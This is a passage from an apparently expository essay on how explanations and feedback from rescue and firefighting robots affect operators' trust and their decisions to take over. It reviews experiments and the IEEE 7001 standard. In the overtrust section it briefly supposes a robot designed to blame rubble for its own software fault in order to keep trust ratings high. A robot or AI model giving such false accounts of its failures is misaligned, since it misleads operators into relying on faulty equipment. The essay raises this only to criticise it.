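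The experiment measured attention but not delegation, because participants could not drive either robot. They watched both robots more closely when the robots reported low reliability. A short warning may be enough to make an operator look, while the reason for it becomes useful when she has to decide what to do.

### Confidence feedback and takeovers

Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues studied takeovers more directly in a 2013 experiment on robot failures and feedback. Participants could choose between autonomous and more manual control, and a display showed the robot's confidence in its own performance as high, neutral or low.

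According to Gabrecht, overall stated trust was the same with and without this feedback, but people who received it left the autonomous mode more often when reliability was low. A study relying only on questionnaires would have missed this effect on delegation.

With more transparency, operators in this experiment drove manually more, and they did so when the robot was likely to make mistakes, as operators with calibrated trust should. This result is compatible with the claim by Kruijff and colleagues, which concerns a capable robot that its operator does not understand. It also shows that counting takeovers is a poor way to judge a display unless researchers also record how well the robot was working.

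Participants also left the autonomous mode when the robot's displayed confidence fell from high to neutral. If a robot shows neutral confidence whenever it encounters a little smoke, its operator may spend much of the mission driving it manually. Designers would have to set the warning level based on how much worse the robot actually performs and the drawbacks of a takeover.

Smiling and frowning faces produced more sudden changes of control than plus and minus signs, so Desai and colleagues recommended the plus and minus signs to keep trust steadier. An operator may read a frown as an instruction to take over when the designers only meant her to watch more closely.

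### A fuller display in a simulated search

Gabrecht later ran an experiment closer to search and rescue. Thirty people, a mix of staff, students and members of the public, searched a simulated building with a robot that they could drive with a game controller or leave to navigate by itself. Each person searched once with a level 1 display and once with a display covering all three levels. Half searched cluttered rooms for several kinds of target, while the others had an easier search for victims only.

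The simpler display showed the robot's current goal, its next waypoints and whether it was working. The fuller display added lines between the waypoints, a log of what the robot was doing and why, an estimate of the total number of targets, a count of those found so far, and the robot's current reliability. Each search had six targets, and Gabrecht programmed the same schedule of mistakes into every autonomous search.

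| Measure | Level 1 display | All three levels | Significant difference reported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated trust, per cent | 74.5 | 80.7 | Yes |
| Targets found, per cent | 88.3 | 82.8 | No |
| Workload score | 52.5 | 52.8 | No |
| Targets the robot missed but the operator found, per cent of all targets | 32 | 22 | Yes |
| Targets both missed in autonomous mode, per cent of all targets | 9 | 12 | No |

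The increase in stated trust is hard to interpret. Most of it came from questions about whether the robot provided feedback, gave appropriate information and communicated with people. The fuller display was designed to do these things, so a higher score partly confirms that participants noticed the difference between the displays.

Participants drove by hand for an average of 37 per cent of the time, and the fuller display did not significantly change this. Of the experiments with rescue robots described here, this one most directly tests whether fuller explanations increase delegation.

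The test was still limited. Even the simpler display showed the robot's goal and plan, so no participant used a robot as hard to understand as the one in NIFTi's tunnel. The programmed mistakes mainly concerned missed targets, and explaining those may affect driving less than explaining why a robot is stuck. With only 30 participants, the experiment could also have failed to detect a modest change.

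An average can also hide changes in when people drove. Some participants said they took control when the reliability reading was low and gave it back when it was high. If they drove less at other times, the total would stay about the same while their use of autonomy became better calibrated. Counting the switches at each reliability level would have shown whether this happened.

Operators caught fewer of the robot's mistakes with the fuller display, but this drop is less certain than it looks in the table. With the simpler display, the robot missed 41 per cent of all targets in autonomous mode, and participants caught 78 per cent of those misses. With the fuller display, it missed 34 per cent and they caught 65 per cent. Part of the drop therefore came from there being fewer misses to catch. Gabrecht reports a very large difference between the two patterns of results (a chi-square statistic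 of 69.65), but a standard test on her rounded percentages gives about 6.6, which is not significant (p ≈ 0.16). The experiment gives only weak evidence that the fuller display made error detection worse, and no good evidence that it improved detection.

Participants nevertheless preferred the fuller display by 21 to 9. With it, they also estimated the remaining battery charge and the number of rooms and targets covered more accurately, with an average error of 9 per cent instead of 15. However, the fuller display stated the number of rooms and targets, so the lower error may show only that participants had read it.

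Another of Gabrecht's experiments suggests why better explanations might not improve performance. She compared people who could use autonomy with people who always drove by hand, with 13 people in each group. Autonomy significantly improved the search over manual driving only with the most reliable robot, which worked correctly 97 per cent of the time on average. Gabrecht considered such reliability unattainable in 2016. With a less reliable robot, persuading people to delegate more may not help them find more victims.

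### When a robot declines to help

A robot can also lose an operator's trust by doing something sensible that she doesn't know about. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Robots Say No*, using a firefighting game that lasted about 20 minutes. The 38 players put out some fires alone and needed a robot's help with others. Halfway through, the robot was helping someone else leave the building, out of the player's sight, so it did not come when called.

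For half of the players, the robot's message was just "I'm busy." The others learned that it had to help someone evacuate first. The robot became available again after 30 seconds in both cases. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 at nine points in the game:

| Message | Before the refusal | Just after | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

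Trust fell by similar amounts in both groups, but recovered almost completely among players who had received the explanation. The final difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.026). An explanation may therefore help restore trust even if it does not prevent the initial loss. A single measurement straight after the refusal would not have shown this benefit.

The result was weaker on a longer trust questionnaire, which players completed before and after the game. Scores fell from 70.6 to 64.2 without the explanation and from 72.2 to 66.4 with it. Webb and colleagues emphasise that only the first fall was statistically significant, but the two falls differ by only 0.6 points, which is weak evidence that the explanation reduced the loss of trust. Players who received the explanation did, however, rate the robot higher on integrity and on acting as part of the team.

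The study measured how much players said they trusted the robot, not how much they delegated to it. Players could call the robot only for particular tasks, and needed it for some of the fires, so they could not show distrust by doing everything themselves. They also could not check whether someone really needed help. The result shows that a believable reason can restore trust, but not that people can tell a true reason from a false one.

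Operators also forgive a single refusal more easily than repeated failure. Webb and colleagues cite work by Esterwood and Robert in which no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully repaired trust after several violations. At Montelibretti the robot often failed to complete its actions. A firefighter might accept the first explanation and still take over after the fifth, especially after learning from the explanations that the same obstacle would keep stopping the robot.

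### A firefighting robot that proposes where to go

Verhagen designed TEAMS (Transparent and Explainable Autonomy for Mapping and Searching) as an alternative to steering a firefighting robot by camera. The system proposes intermediate destinations, explains them and drives the robot there autonomously. This could help in smoke, where a camera shows the operator little of the route.

TEAMS explains a choice before the robot moves, whereas the failure messages in the pallet example appear only after it has stopped. If an operator knows that the robot's next destination has a view into an unexplored room, she can decide whether that matters for the mission before the robot spends two minutes getting there. She may also be more patient when it takes an indirect route.

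Verhagen evaluated people's interactions with the robot in person and also showed recorded interactions to non-experts and firefighting experts. Viewers of a recording can judge whether an explanation is clear, but they don't have to decide whether to take the joystick, so their judgements provide little evidence about why operators take back manual control.

In separate simulations of morally sensitive situations, people seemed to prefer being more involved to giving the software more autonomy. They also took on more moral responsibility when the software explained the possible consequences of a decision. This suggests that an explanation can make people want to decide for themselves because they understand what is at stake. For example, an operator might take over after learning that a shorter route passes close to a casualty.

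Another of Verhagen's simulations, which measured trust calibration, gave first evidence that people judge a machine's abilities more accurately when they carry out joint actions with it. If so, an operator may learn more from working through a few obstacles with the robot than from reading about them.

### Extra information under stress

An operator who is watching video, speaking to the commander and looking for victims may have no attention left for explanations. Experiments have had mixed results on whether extra information raises workload, perhaps because the kind of information matters more than the amount. Gabrecht found no increase with the fuller display, and she cites an experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues with the same result. But she also cites Desai, who found that reliability feedback raised workload, and Helldin, who found that detailed information about a system's settings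 raised it while information about the system's uncertainty lowered it.

People can also keep their workload down by ignoring part of the display. Nine of Gabrecht's 30 participants thought the fuller version had too much information, and some said they could not check everything at once. Two forgot to look at the robot's log altogether. An unchanged workload score is therefore weak evidence that people took in the extra information.

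None of these people was searching a real disaster site. Gabrecht saw something closer to one when she joined a course for British urban search and rescue technicians. In one exercise, the rescuers drilled a small hole in a concrete wall. Their search camera took two to three minutes to start, so instead of waiting they pushed a phone through the hole and took a picture. Rescuers this unwilling to wait are unlikely to read a log of a robot's reasoning.

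Without an explanation, operators have to work out why a robot has stopped, which may take more attention than reading "gap too narrow". Even CSIRO's expert operators wanted clearer warnings. The stress objection is therefore a poor argument against giving a short reason when the robot fails, though it is a good argument against a crowded screen.

Gabrecht suggests showing some information only when it matters. Her participants mostly looked at the temperature when they saw or heard a fire, so the display could hide it until the robot gets too hot. The map and the number of targets found could stay visible, because people used them throughout. She also recommends a large, uncluttered screen that rescuers can operate in gloves and read when they are exhausted.

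### Trust that the robot has not earned

A second objection is that messages can make people trust a robot more without making the robot any better. Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, showed a related problem outdoors with a robot dog and 80 students. Each student took turns with the robot searching for cubes whose symbols helped decode a message. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which either found useful cubes or mostly failed to.

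In some runs the robot was attentive. It followed the student around, did a "happy dance" when she found a useful cube and lowered its head when she did not. In others it was inattentive, keeping its distance and not responding. Students who worked with an attentive but incompetent robot reported about as much trust in its abilities as those who worked with a competent one. Trust was much lower when the robot was both incompetent and inattentive.

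The students then chose the missing shape in each of nine pattern puzzles. The robot recommended an answer to each puzzle by standing next to it, and five of its recommendations were wrong. Students who had worked with the attentive but incompetent robot followed its wrong advice about as often as those who had worked with a competent one. They followed it more often than students whose robot had been incompetent and inattentive, although this difference was only just significant (p = 0.05).

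The experiment measured stated trust and reliance on advice, and both were poorly calibrated. The robot communicated by following and gesturing, so the experiment did not test explanations. Participants also did not have to decide whether to drive the robot. The experiment is relevant to rescue work because friendly behaviour can hide poor performance. For example, a robot that keeps getting stuck but apologises cheerfully might encourage its operator to wait when she should take over.

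People may overtrust a robot even without such encouragement. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide people through a building, then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had just seen it navigate badly. In smaller follow-up tests, most people did not leave the way they had come in, even when the robot directed them to a dark room with no visible exit.

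The participants were people looking for a way out, not trained operators deciding whether to drive a robot. Following a guide also takes less effort than taking the controls. The experiment therefore cannot predict what a firefighter would do at Montelibretti, but it gives a reason not to treat more reliance as success.

Some explanations might make overtrust worse. Webb and colleagues cite an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot departed from a person's instructions and then gave one of several reasons. Blaming external factors repaired trust best, and admitting a failure of integrity repaired it least. A designer who wanted only high trust ratings would have a reason to make the robot blame rubble for a software fault, and the operator would then send the still-faulty robot into the next gap.

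Better information can correct overtrust, provided that it includes the robot's limits. In Desai and colleagues' experiment, feedback about low confidence led people to take over. Gabrecht cites a related study by Kaniarasu and colleagues in which people generally overtrusted the automation when they received no such feedback. To prevent overtrust, displays should therefore report problems as clearly as successes. Researchers should also test each display with both a good and a poor robot. If operators delegate more to both, the display has increased their trust without helping them judge which robot deserves it.

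### When to explain, and what to teach first

The effect of a message may depend on its timing. In a simulated evacuation described in *Timing is key for robot trust repair* (Robinette et al., 2015), people were more likely to follow a robot again if it apologised or gave reasons when it next asked for their trust than if it did so straight after its mistake. This suggests that a rescue robot should repeat a short reason when the operator is about to choose the next waypoint. For example, after getting stuck at one gap, the robot could display "Last gap was too narrow; this one is 20 cm wider" at the next.

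A robot must interrupt its operator with messages that protect it or a casualty. If one of its tracks is about to slip off a ledge, she needs the warning immediately, however it affects her trust. The reason for a detour could wait until she finishes speaking on the radio.

To choose the right moment for an explanation, the software would need to estimate how busy the operator is. Kruijff and colleagues planned to study what a robot should communicate, and when, in relation to the task and the operator's estimated stress and workload. Such estimates can be wrong, because a silent operator may be free to read or may be concentrating on what looks like a hand in the rubble. A button that shows the latest explanation would let the operator choose the moment herself, without relying on an estimate.

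Training could provide some of the explanation before the mission. Operators could learn how wide a gap the robot needs, what smoke does to its scanner and how long it normally takes to find a detour. A message such as "gap too narrow" would then be enough. Verhagen also stresses training for operators of TEAMS.

One result in Gabrecht's experiment with recorded missions seems to support the idea that explanations can train people. Participants scored 37 per cent with the less talkative robot if they used it first, but 65 per cent if they had already used the one that gave explanations. Gabrecht suggests that the latter group carried over what it had learned from the explanations.

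However, participants who began with the explaining robot did better in both missions:

| Order of robots | First mission | Second mission |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining robot first | 52 per cent | 65 per cent |
| Less talkative robot first | 37 per cent | 55 per cent |

The group that started with the robot that gave explanations may have contained more capable people. Both groups also improved with practice, by 13 and 18 points. To find out whether explanations train operators, researchers would have to compare the groups' abilities beforehand, then give both groups a robot that gives no explanations and see which group handled it better.

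Gabrecht argues that British rescue teams need a robot that takes very little training, because search and rescue comes on top of their ordinary firefighting duties. This limits how much information designers can leave to training instead of showing on the screen. A volunteer who last used the robot six months ago may have forgotten how wide a gap it needs, and would still benefit from seeing both measurements.

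### What the IEEE 7001 standard asks for

A fire service that wants a transparent robot has to specify transparency in terms a manufacturer can meet. It can use IEEE 7001, a standard that the engineering association IEEE approved in 2021, which defines levels of transparency from 0 (none) to 5 for several groups of people, including users, bystanders, safety certifiers and accident investigators. These levels are different from the three levels of Chen and colleagues, which describe what a display shows.

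For users, the levels ask for roughly the following:

| Level | What the user gets | Example for a rescue robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Documentation of how the system behaves | A manual that states which gaps the robot can pass |
| 2 | Interactive training material | A simulator in which the robot gets stuck |
| 3 | An explanation, on request, of what the system has just done | A button that shows why the robot stopped |
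| 4 | An explanation, on request, of what it would do in a given situation | An answer to "What will the robot do if the radio fails?" |
| 5 | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and situation | Short warnings while the operator is busy and more detail when she is free |

The standard lets a buyer choose the level for each group. A service might specify level 3 for its operators and a more detailed record for accident investigators, who have time to read it. Unlike the EU's legal transparency duties, the standard is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it.

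A tester can check that pressing the button produces an explanation, but finding out whether firefighters then take over at better moments requires an experiment. Firefighters would operate a robot that they could drive by hand whenever they liked, and researchers would record how well it was working each time they took over. Researchers could use the pallet example, blocking the robot's path in the same place for every operator, varying only the message, and including some runs in which the detour succeeds and others in which it fails. A useful message would lead operators to wait more often when the detour was going to work and to take over sooner when it was not.
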